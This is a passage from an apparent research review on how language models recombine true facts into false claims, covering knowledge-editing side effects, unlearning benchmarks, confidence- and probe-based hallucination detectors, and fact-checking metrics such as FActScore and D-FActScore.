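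Leaks can also happen within a single prompt. *But is it really in Rome?* describes another project in which researchers edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When they gave the model "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from", it continued with "Rome". The edited location was apparently strong enough to affect the next sentence, which had nothing to do with the Louvre.

### RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark for measuring such side effects. It contains 2,000 recent facts and 2,000 false ones, and half of the false ones are about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions of six types. Here are the types for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

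| Type | Example question | Should the edit change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling other than Nicholas Carminowe? | No |
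| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions whose original answer the model had known. Even so, average scores for editing methods that change weights were only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Scores for subject aliasing were high, at 86.8% or more. After ROME edits to GPT-2, however, the model scored 27% on logical generalisation and 38% on each type of compositionality.

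Relation specificity was also 38%, so GPT-2 lost most of the other facts that the researchers tested about the edited subject. This may be because those facts share a key with the edited one in ROME's formula.

The consequences of an edit were harder to update for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts linked to them, so an edit has more consequences.

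Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures for each of several models. These are the results for ROME.

| Model | Old answer | No answer, such as "unknown" | Wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

The old answers are the most likely source of sentences that mix old and new facts, and they account for about a quarter of the failures. The last column includes guesses and nonsense, though it may also include leaked facts like Millikan's medical career. So not all of these failures are recombined claims, and for LLaMA at least 45% are not.

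A much simpler method left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. It beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. In 71% of the cases where LLaMA still failed, it gave no answer.

Newer editing methods still often fail to update facts that follow from an edit. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods, including MEMIT, on 100 edits to popular subjects. All three scored between 19% and 26% on logical generalisation and zero on the second type of compositionality, in which the question refers to the edited subject through another entity.

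### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) focuses on questions that need two to four facts in sequence. Its main dataset has 9,218 chains of facts, each with one to four false edits. In one chain, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question is which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. The answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

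The researchers used only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall, and ran their tests on a subset of 3,000. They asked each question in three wordings and counted the question as correct if the model answered at least one wording correctly.

| Method on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chained questions correct | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
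| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

MEND trains a second network to work out the weight changes needed for an edit. The unedited model is the fairest comparison, because GPT-J often failed to chain facts even before any edits. After an edit with MEMIT, GPT-J could repeat nearly every new fact but could rarely use one in a longer chain.

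A second dataset has 1,868 chains with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023, such as a new prime minister. MEMIT inserted all these new facts, but accuracy on the chains fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. So the strangeness of the false facts isn't the only cause of the low scores.

These methods may fail partly because they adjust the new value until the model outputs the new object, which doesn't guarantee that later layers can use that object to look up a further fact. They may also fail because a question never produces the edited key. *But is it really in Rome?* edited a model to change the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English. The model answered English when the prompt named her, but still answered French when the prompt described her through one of her films.

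Zhong and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the new facts outside the weights. Their system, MeLLo, splits a question into steps, answers each one, and checks the answer against a searchable list of edits. With GPT-J, it answered 38.9% of the chained questions correctly when the list held the edits for one chain, but only 14.2% when it held those for all 3,000. With GPT-3.5 and the real changes, the score fell less, from 91.1% to 85.5%, as the list grew to full length.

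These scores don't separate old answers from leaks and guesses. After the WALL-E edits, "Emeryville" would be an old answer. "Glasgow" would mix old and new facts, because the model would have used the new creator but the university's old location.

### Predicting where an edit will leak

If leaks follow overlaps in storage, researchers should be able to predict them before making an edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argued that side effects come mainly from correlations between a model's internal representations. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, turned this idea into a simple score called CLaRE, which is the cosine similarity between two facts' hidden states. They take each hidden state at the last token of the fact's subject, in the last of the layers most important for recall.

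The researchers collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. For each of three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts, with one fact to edit and one that should stay the same. They applied five editing methods and measured how much the model's output on the second fact changed. They then ranked the pairs by overlap and by the size of this change, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

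The correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. An older method, which compares the weight changes that training on each fact would require, reached 0.31 to 0.69. CLaRE was also nearly three times as fast, because it needs only part of one forward pass per fact.

This is strong evidence that facts with similar representations disturb each other. Some of the agreement is expected, because when these editing methods change the output for one key, they also change it for similar keys. The researchers also chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would.

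A large change in a model's output probabilities doesn't necessarily produce a false claim. The probability of the right answer might fall from 90% to 60% without changing what the model writes. CLaRE also can't predict which wrong answer a model will give, so it doesn't show whether the model has attached the edited fact's object to the other subject.

### Several facts about one person

Overlap is greatest when two facts have the same subject. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) tested what happens when MEMIT inserts many facts about one person at once. They wrote 100 facts about a man called John Smith, such as his sport and country of origin, and compared them with the same facts about 100 different subjects.

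MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two facts about Smith and fell below 50% with ten. With all 100, it was 27% to 38% in four models, compared with 99% to 100% when the facts were about different subjects. This happens because Smith's sport and country have the same key, but MEMIT calculates a separate new value for each, and a matrix can't turn one key into two values. Its least-squares fit tends toward the average of the two, which may not work for either fact.

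MEMIT-Merge instead searches for a single value that makes the model answer all the questions about Smith correctly:

*v* = argmin Σ −log *P*(*o*ⱼ | *s*, *r*ⱼ),

where *s* is Smith and the sum runs over his facts, each with a relation *r*ⱼ and an object *o*ⱼ. This kept the success rate above 90% at a point where MEMIT's had fallen to about 50%. With 100 facts it still reached only 51% to 71%.

One value can serve many questions, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that a subject's state holds many attributes at once. It also makes mix-ups between those attributes plausible. But the editing study measures how often edits succeed, so it doesn't show whether a failed edit about Smith's country left the old answer, produced a guess or gave an attribute from another of his facts.

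### Updating the consequences as well

If an editing method doesn't work out the consequences of a new fact, researchers can insert those too. ChainEdit finds rules in Wikidata by looking for paths that often connect the same two entities, such as the rule that a person's mother is the spouse of their father. A language model then judges which rules hold generally. After an edit that makes Carol the father of Alice, the system queries the edited model for Carol's spouse. If the model outputs "Mary", the system inserts that Carol is Alice's father and that Mary is Alice's mother.

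In tests on popular subjects from RippleEdits, this raised MEMIT's score for logical generalisation on Llama-3-8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because the added facts often had the same subject. MEMIT-Merge nearly eliminated that loss and raised logical generalisation to 61.5%.

The improvement is large, but the researchers looked for rules about the same relations that the benchmark tests. The rules could also create recombined claims. For example, if Alice's father has remarried, his spouse is not her mother. If the model is wrong about Carol's spouse, ChainEdit writes that mistake into a second fact.

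Some edits have more than one reasonable consequence. If an edit makes two people siblings, either could acquire the other's father. Dong and colleagues let the user choose between the two updates. They also point out that the original benchmark can mark a sensible inference as wrong. If an edit says that someone graduated from a university that the model places in the wrong city, the model may reason correctly from the edit and still give the wrong location. Their revised tests therefore remove questions that depend on facts the model lacks, replace those facts with the model's own versions, or supply them in the prompt.

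Updating more facts can also corrupt more of the facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both effects in GPT-J. Averaged over five editing methods, 63% of the facts that should have changed did, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Facts were more likely to go wrong if their keys were close to the edited fact's key or to many other keys.

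Their method plans the new values for an edit and its consequences together, by minimising

Σ −log *P*(*o*ᵢ | *v*ᵢ) + *α* Σ (1 + *d*ᵢ)‖*v*ᵢ − *Wk*ᵢ‖² + *β* Σ *s*ᵢⱼ‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖².

The first term favours values that produce the intended answers. The second keeps each change small, especially if the key resembles that of a fact that should stay the same (large *d*ᵢ). The third keeps two new values close together if their keys are close (large *s*ᵢⱼ), because a matrix can't easily give very different outputs for nearly identical keys. *α* and *β* set the weight of the last two terms.

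If the planned values still wouldn't produce the intended answers, the method cancels the edit, which leaves the outdated fact in the model. The method improved both the propagation and preservation measures on RippleEdits by at least 7.0%.

### Removing knowledge

Researchers also try to make models forget dangerous information, which they call *unlearning*. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, studied how this affects nearby knowledge. They started from 584 topics in a test of hazardous biology, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write multiple-choice questions about them. The result was 352,961 questions, grouped by how closely each article resembled the original topic. The ripple effect at distance *x* is

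*R*(*x*) = average of (accuracy before unlearning − accuracy after unlearning)

over all topics at that distance.

Eight unlearning methods all reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy most near the removed topic. For nearly all of them, accuracy recovered with distance from it, though faster for some than for others. With TAR and GradDiff, the drop was steep and persisted at all distances.

Accuracy was much lower on the original test questions than on new questions about closely related topics. The methods may therefore have suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge.

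Most of this damage looks like lost knowledge rather than recombination. If a model that has forgotten something about vaccines chooses a wrong option that names a real disease, it may be guessing among the four answers. Unlearning also removes information without supplying a new object that the model could attach to another subject. Although RippleBench is good evidence that related knowledge is hard to separate, it is weak evidence that disturbing this knowledge produces false combinations.

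### Learning new facts by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can cause both leaks and missing consequences. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J on one false statement at a time, the model learned every statement. But before training, the model gave the true object a higher probability than the newly taught one for 83% of prompts about similar subjects. Afterwards it did so for only 10%, and for the rest it favoured the new object, which was false for those subjects. Limiting the size of the weight changes prevented most of this leakage, but the new fact then carried over to only 48% of rewordings.

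In the ChainEdit tests on Llama-3-8B, fine-tuning scored 19.2% on logical generalisation, about the same as MEMIT. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 23.7%. Also training on the consequences of each edit raised these scores to 65.5% and 65.7% respectively. So an edit can fail to update related facts even when the method doesn't write values to keys. But the conflict between facts about one person comes largely from writing values to keys, since fine-tuning succeeded almost as often with 100 facts about John Smith as with facts about 100 different subjects.

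All these experiments trained models on isolated statements. In ordinary training, a fact appears in many documents, along with some of its consequences. Researchers can imitate this by fine-tuning a model on many synthetic documents that treat a new fact as true. Articles about a new president would probably also mention the new first lady, so the model wouldn't have to infer who she is.

This could help, because the small models that Karmim and colleagues trained could combine facts only about people whose facts had appeared together in training. But documents can't state every consequence, and a model might still answer from its old knowledge about those they omit. Richer training data may also teach accidental links, like the one that led fine-tuned models to infer that a fictitious man codes in Java. A good test of implanted facts would therefore include questions about consequences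 that the documents never mention, and about similar subjects whose facts should not change.

### From edits to natural errors

Editing experiments are good evidence that facts share storage. Editing one fact also alters others, and the similarity between their representations predicts how much. Ordinary training can cause similar interference, as in Wang and Sun's account of the reversal curse.

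But ordinary training makes many small changes, and later examples can correct one that wrongly affects other facts, whereas ROME makes a single large change to one matrix. The model that generated the claim that Obama was from Rome contained a value optimised to produce that city. There is no reason to think that normal training makes facts about the Louvre affect unrelated answers as strongly.

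Most edits also contradict what the model learned from a large amount of text. A model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome still has many stored links between the tower and Paris, so it isn't surprising that they resurface. The closest natural equivalent to such an edit is probably a fact that changed shortly before training ended, so that most of the training text still gave the old version.

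A successful edit also doesn't prove that the fact was originally stored where the edit was made. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit overlapped only partly with those that seemed to matter most for recall. The pattern of damage also depends on the method used. In RippleBench, the damage curves for a given unlearning method were nearly identical across four families of models, so they may reflect the method more than how any one model organises its knowledge.

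A more direct test would use an unedited model. If shared storage causes mix-ups without editing, the model should more often confuse people whose representations overlap than equally famous people whose representations don't. CLaRE could supply the overlap scores, but Baser and colleagues compared those scores only with changes that followed an edit.

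## Do a model's confidence and internal signals reveal recombined claims?

Checking a chatbot's answer against an outside source takes time, and a convenient source doesn't always exist. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use only the model's probabilities, stated confidence, answers to repeated questions or hidden states. Each kind of detector works only if false answers differ from true ones in the signal it measures, and recombined claims may often not differ in that way.

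### Four kinds of detector

The cheapest detectors use probabilities that the model computes anyway. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the model found its own words. For an answer of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to token *i*, based on everything before it. If an answer has two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, its perplexity is 2. Entropy, −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), runs over every possible next token *v*, so it also reflects the options that the model didn't choose. Both measures assume that a model spreads its probability more widely when its answer is false.

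Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. The model can rate its confidence from 1 to 5, or researchers can ask it whether its answer is true and use the probability it assigns to the word "True" as a score, called P(True). Both versions rely on the model being able to recognise a false answer after giving it.

A third kind of detector asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree. The best-known version, *semantic entropy*, groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Honolulu" and "the city of Honolulu" count as one. If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*,

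semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

This assumes that true answers stay the same and false ones vary.

Probes test the hidden states for a difference between true and false answers. This method relies on false answers leaving a recognisable pattern there, and on new errors resembling those in the probe's training data.

### Ten cities or one

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where Brenda Johnston was born and gets ten different cities. Each city forms its own group with a tenth of the answers, so the semantic entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. If someone asks where Obama was born and all ten answers are "Chicago", there is only one group and the semantic entropy is 0. It would also be 0 if all ten were "Honolulu". With six answers of "Chicago" and four of "Honolulu", it would be about 0.67.

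A detector that flags anything above 1 would catch the guesses about Johnston but miss the wrong answer "Chicago" for Obama, even in the mixed case. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would catch the mixed case, but no cut-off can separate ten wrong answers of "Chicago" from ten correct answers of "Honolulu".

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies errors of this kind. It calls an error *self-consistent* if 15 further answers all mean the same as the model's first, wrong answer, and *inconsistent* otherwise. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers when Llama 3.1 8B answers trivia questions from TriviaQA.

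| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, because the researchers selected errors whose answers didn't vary. The drops for the other methods are more informative, because they show that errors the model repeats also tend to have a high probability, pass the model's own check and have hidden states more like those of correct answers.

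Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be self-consistent, the kind these detectors handle worst.

How many errors count as self-consistent depends partly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks words. Tan and colleagues used 0.5. When Simhi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in tests on Mistral models, semantic entropy classed even more of the errors as certain.

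Overshadowing should often produce self-consistent errors, but not every self-consistent error is a recombined claim. A model could repeat a common misconception from its training text or invent the same book title every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also documents errors with high probability and low semantic entropy in models that could give the right answer.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, although the larger model could probably answer many of them correctly. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a probe on the first model. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, this raised the AUROC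 from 0.83 to 0.88 with Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, and to 0.85 with a 3B Llama model. The probe on the 70B model alone scored 0.87, so most of that gain came from using a larger model to check the answer.

### Detectors that find admitted doubt

Some detectors get credit for flagging errors that users could spot by reading the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* separates confident errors from answers in which the model openly expresses doubt. Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to the doubtful answers.

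The researchers then re-sorted the errors, this time also trying an instruction that invited the model to answer "I don't know" when unsure. Most of the errors that no rewording could correct moved to the doubtful group, which shrank the original group from 36% of all errors to 4%. The detectors missed about half of the errors that stayed in that group, though results varied widely between detectors. This pattern makes sense, because the errors left are those the model still states confidently when "I don't know" is an option.

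### The surname experiment

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces some confident errors to accidental patterns in the training data. The researchers created profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with each person described in 50 ways, and then on questions and answers about 5,000 of those 10,000.

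They also made surnames predict attributes. Each person got the attribute assigned to their surname with probability *ρ*, and a random one otherwise. If the surname Howell is assigned the birthplace Camden and *ρ* is 0.9, at least 90% of Howells were born in Camden. If *ρ* is 0, surnames don't predict attributes. Every statement in the training data is true of the person it describes, so the data contain no errors to copy.

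To test detectors, the researchers asked the model where people were born. Half the questions were about 2,000 people from the training data. The other half were about people the model had never seen, whom the researchers created by changing the middle names of the first group. They counted every answer about these new people as a hallucination.

At *ρ* = 0, some detectors worked well. As *ρ* rose to 0.9, performance fell sharply for perplexity, linear probes, two versions of entropy and an attention-based score. The models also increasingly gave the birthplace that matched the surname. Detector performance fell in the same way when the researchers taught the profiles to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

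A similar problem arose when they linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about. Perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly without the link, but its performance fell sharply as the link grew stronger. So the wording of a question can be a misleading cue, just as a fact about a person can.

### Refusal training

Wang and colleagues next trained models to answer "I don't know" when asked about people they had never seen. They tested these models on 5,000 people from the training data and 5,000 new people whose names followed the same distribution.

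As *ρ* rose, the models refused fewer questions about new people and correctly answered fewer questions about familiar ones. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million.

The wrong responses about familiar people were almost all unnecessary refusals, not false birthplaces or employers. The models also answered questions about unfamiliar people, so they had trouble telling the two groups apart. This may be because a model learns fewer details about each person in training when a surname already predicts most answers, which leaves it less information for recognising who is familiar.

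Refusal also did not carry over between attributes. For example, a model that had learned to refuse questions about new people's universities was no more likely to refuse questions about their employers.

### Real questions and Wikipedia

Nobody can set *ρ* for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly the things in a question are linked to the model's answer. They tested four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and calculated

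*J* = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention either),

where "both" means the entities in the question and those in the answer. If 20 articles mention both and 400 mention at least one, *J* is 0.05. They then sorted the answers into five groups by *J*.

The models' stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose with *J*, and so did the share of the ten answers that agreed. Wang and colleagues report that this happened even when the answers were wrong. They also tested the detectors from the surname experiment on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two models whose internals they could read. All the detectors got worse as *J* rose, and in the group with the highest *J*, most were barely better than guessing.

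In one example, a model had to name the academic society that elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. *J* is 0.0785 between "computer scientist" and the ACM, and 0.0099 between "computer scientist" and the Academy.

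Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the general link between computer scientists and the ACM. But Adve's own name is also more closely linked to the ACM (0.0006) than to the Academy (0.0002), and she is an ACM fellow. So the model may have substituted one true fact about her for another, as in the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. The model would give the same answer under either explanation, probably with the same confidence.

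*J* is only a rough proxy for what a model has learned. It counts Wikipedia articles that mention two things, regardless of what they say about them, and models also learn from much other text. The test is also correlational, so questions with high *J* might differ in other ways that make errors harder to detect, such as having more wrong answers that are closely related to the right one.

### Why a model that generalises uses the pattern

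Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that confidence can't solve the problem. They represent each person as a point on a sphere, with a label of +1 or −1. In one part of the sphere, people who are close together have the same label 99% of the time, like people who share a surname that helps predict the label. In the rest, each label is set by a coin flip, so a model can only memorise it.

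The model outputs a number for each person. Its sign is the model's answer, and its distance from zero is the model's confidence. In an area where 99% of labels are +1, the best prediction for a new person is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. Where labels are random, the best prediction is 0.

The researchers study *kernel regression*, which predicts a label from the labels of similar examples. They prove that, under certain technical conditions, its predictions for new people approach these best values as the training data grow, even if the model has memorised every training example. A detector that flags confidence below, say, 0.8 will then catch guesses about new people in the random part but miss those in the patterned part.

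A model could avoid misplaced confidence by treating every person as unlike everyone else. It would then be confident only about people it had memorised, so its false claims would be trivial to detect, but it could learn nothing about one person from another. The ability to generalise and the misplaced confidence have the same source, as the overshadowing studies also argue.

The theorem covers kernel regression, which very wide neural networks resemble in a mathematical limit. It is therefore a plausible explanation for language models, but it doesn't prove anything about a real one.

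### What counts as a hallucination in these tests

In the patterned part of the sphere, a confident guess about a new person is right 99% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that confidence can't separate what a model remembers from what it infers, which is different from separating true answers from false ones. A detector that accepted all these guesses would rarely accept a false one, but the false ones would still cause trouble because the model's confidence doesn't distinguish them from the true ones.

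The surname experiment has the same ambiguity. The people with altered middle names don't exist even in the fictional data, so no answer about them could be right. But if they had come from the same population with *ρ* = 0.9, at least nine in ten would have had the attribute that goes with their surname.

Those answers also aren't good examples of recombined claims. By the surface definition they are invented claims, since the people in them don't exist. A surname cue is also a stereotype about a group, whereas a recombined claim in the causal sense draws on stored facts, such as Obama's link to Chicago. The two can work alike, since in both a strong association supplies an answer that wasn't asked for. SimpleQA is more relevant because its questions have right answers, but it doesn't separate stereotypes from misplaced facts either.

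### Flagging false details in long text

Most of these tests use short answers, but a chatbot may write several paragraphs that mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. For training labels, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark names, dates, citations and other details as supported or not. A detail's score is the highest among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

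The table gives the AUROC of two kinds of probe and of older methods on Llama 3.3 70B. The simpler probe is linear and leaves the model unchanged, while the other also involves fine-tuning the model with LoRA.

| Detector | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
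| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

To measure semantic entropy in long text, the researchers cut the text just before a detail and had the model continue it ten times. One likely reason for the low scores is that a sentence can have many true continuations. After "She also wrote", for example, a model could correctly name ten different books.

Asking the model about its own sentences also worked much better for short answers (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) than for long ones (0.58 to 0.68). In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that even models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus rejected some of the true claims in their own answers.

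The probes are still not reliable enough for everyday use. The LoRA probe caught 72% of the false details in long factual answers, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever the probe's score was too high. On SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered from 28% to 50%, but cut the share it answered from 76% to 19%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and right answers from about 21 to 10.

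The labels are sometimes wrong too. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them but also flagged about 16% of the unchanged details.

Later work builds on this approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) uses non-linear probes to find patterns that linear ones miss. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends, a second to check whether it is false, and two more to score the model's corrections and retractions.

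### When no single word is false

A detector that flags false entities has difficulty with recombined claims. Obeso and colleagues point out that a sentence joining two real things by a false relation contains no false entity.

Their labels partly avoid this problem. The instructions required Claude to accept an entity only if it was real and correct in its sentence, so "Chicago" should count as false in a sentence that gives it as Obama's birthplace. When no single word was wrong, the system sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The probes therefore learned from both recombined and invented claims, but their scores don't show how well they detect each kind.

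The same is true of HalluEntity, a set of 157 ChatGPT biographies that Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* One biography correctly gives a man's birth date as 9 March 1941 but wrongly gives his birthplace as Ramos Mejia, a real city in Argentina, so the city is labelled as hallucinated. With Llama 3 8B, five measures of uncertainty had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.78 on these labels. The best one accounts for how rare a word is and how uncertain the model was about earlier words. Even at its best cut-off, only 38% of the details it flagged were false.

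*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to providing the necessary labels. Annotators marked errors in 600 answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. In ChatGPT's answers, 42.7% of errors were wrong entities that a single replacement could fix, 4.7% were wrong relations and 14.2% involved something invented. The first two types roughly fit the surface definition of recombined claims. However, the annotators agreed on the exact type in only 60.3% of cases. The paper's detector also looks up documents, so it doesn't test internal signals.

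Because the Llama 2 models are open, researchers could run them on these answers again and compute one AUROC for wrong entities and another for invented ones. The difference would show whether internal signals miss recombined claims more often. But Obama's Chicago and Johnston's Portland are both wrong entities, so this comparison wouldn't separate them, even though probes scored very differently on these two kinds of error in the study by Cheang and colleagues.

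So far, only the detector that Xu and colleagues trained has separate scores for fabricated entities and for errors about real ones. It did far better on fabricated entities, but this result covers only errors that a model wrote on request.

Another approach is to predict which relations are risky. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests 15 relations. A relation is *linear* if one simple formula can turn a model's representation of the subject into that of the object. The more linear a relation was, the more often models made up an answer about a subject that didn't exist. When the subject was familiar but the fact was not, models were also more likely to give an answer of the right type, such as a city when the question asked for one. Such an answer often names something real that is wrong for that subject, which makes the error hard to spot. A chatbot's developers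 could use linearity to decide where to require stronger evidence before the model answers. But a relation's linearity is the same for every subject, so they can't use it to tell which of two birthplaces is wrong.

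## Do fact-checking systems catch false combinations of true statements?

Fact-checking systems compare a model's text with an outside source, such as an encyclopedia, so they can catch a false birthplace for Obama even if the model's internal signals don't distinguish it from the real one. Most check one small statement at a time. This works well when a single statement contains the false connection, but it can fail when every statement is true and the text combines them wrongly.

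### One statement at a time

The usual method is called *decompose-then-verify*, and its best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model splits a text into atomic facts, and a person or another model checks each one against a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σ [the source supports *a*],

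where *A* is the list of atomic facts in text *y*, the sum runs over every fact *a* in the list, and square brackets again mean 1 for true and 0 for false. If Wikipedia supports 28 of the 35 facts in a biography, the score is 80%. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers.

Splitting sentences into separate facts makes the score fairer, because about 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. In 2023 tests on biographies of 183 people, human checkers gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%.

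FActScore should catch a single false triple such as "Obama was born in Chicago", because Wikipedia gives a different birthplace. It caught a similar error in Perplexity's output, which described James II as the grandfather of the British politician William Waldegrave. According to Wikipedia, James II was the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave, a diplomat who lived much earlier.

Other false links are harder to check because no source contradicts them. Perplexity also listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films. The actress and the film are both real, but neither Wikipedia page mentions the other, so the checkers had to read whole pages and treat the missing mention as evidence against the link. Of 30 unsupported facts that Min and colleagues examined, 43% contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia, while identifying another 23% required reading the entire page.

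Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built automatic checkers that retrieve passages and use a model to judge whether each fact is true. The best of these came within two percentage points of the human score for each chatbot. But these scores are totals, so a wrongly accepted fact cancels out a wrongly rejected one. When ChatGPT checked its own biographies with retrieved passages, it scored them at 65.1%, while the human score was 58.3%, and most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported facts. A passage that mentions both halves of a false link might encourage this mistake, but the researchers didn't count such errors separately.

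The method also assumes that pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. People who share a name can break that assumption.

### Two people with one name

Suppose Wikipedia has pages on two men called Peter Lorne, a painter and an engineer. A model writes a biography of one Peter Lorne that contains ten atomic facts, six true of the painter and four true of the engineer. Wikipedia supports all ten facts about "Peter Lorne", so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it describes a man who never existed.

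To deal with this problem, Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, introduced D-FActScore. It puts facts in the same group if a reader with no other knowledge would think they describe the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group, and checks the facts in that group against that page alone:

D-FActScore(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) Σᵢ Σ [page *i* supports *a*],

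where the first sum runs over the groups and the second over the facts in group *i*.

All ten facts about Peter Lorne fall into one group, and the painter's page matches it best. That page supports six of the facts, so D-FActScore is 6/10, or 60%. If the text had made clear that there were two men, each man's facts would be checked against his own page and the score would be 100%. The measure therefore penalises merging the two men, but not writing about both. It can miss part of a merger if some of the engineer's facts, such as his nationality, are also true of the painter.

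Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people. They gave five models the top five passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a man known for American football.

Human annotators read 100 biographies from each of three models.

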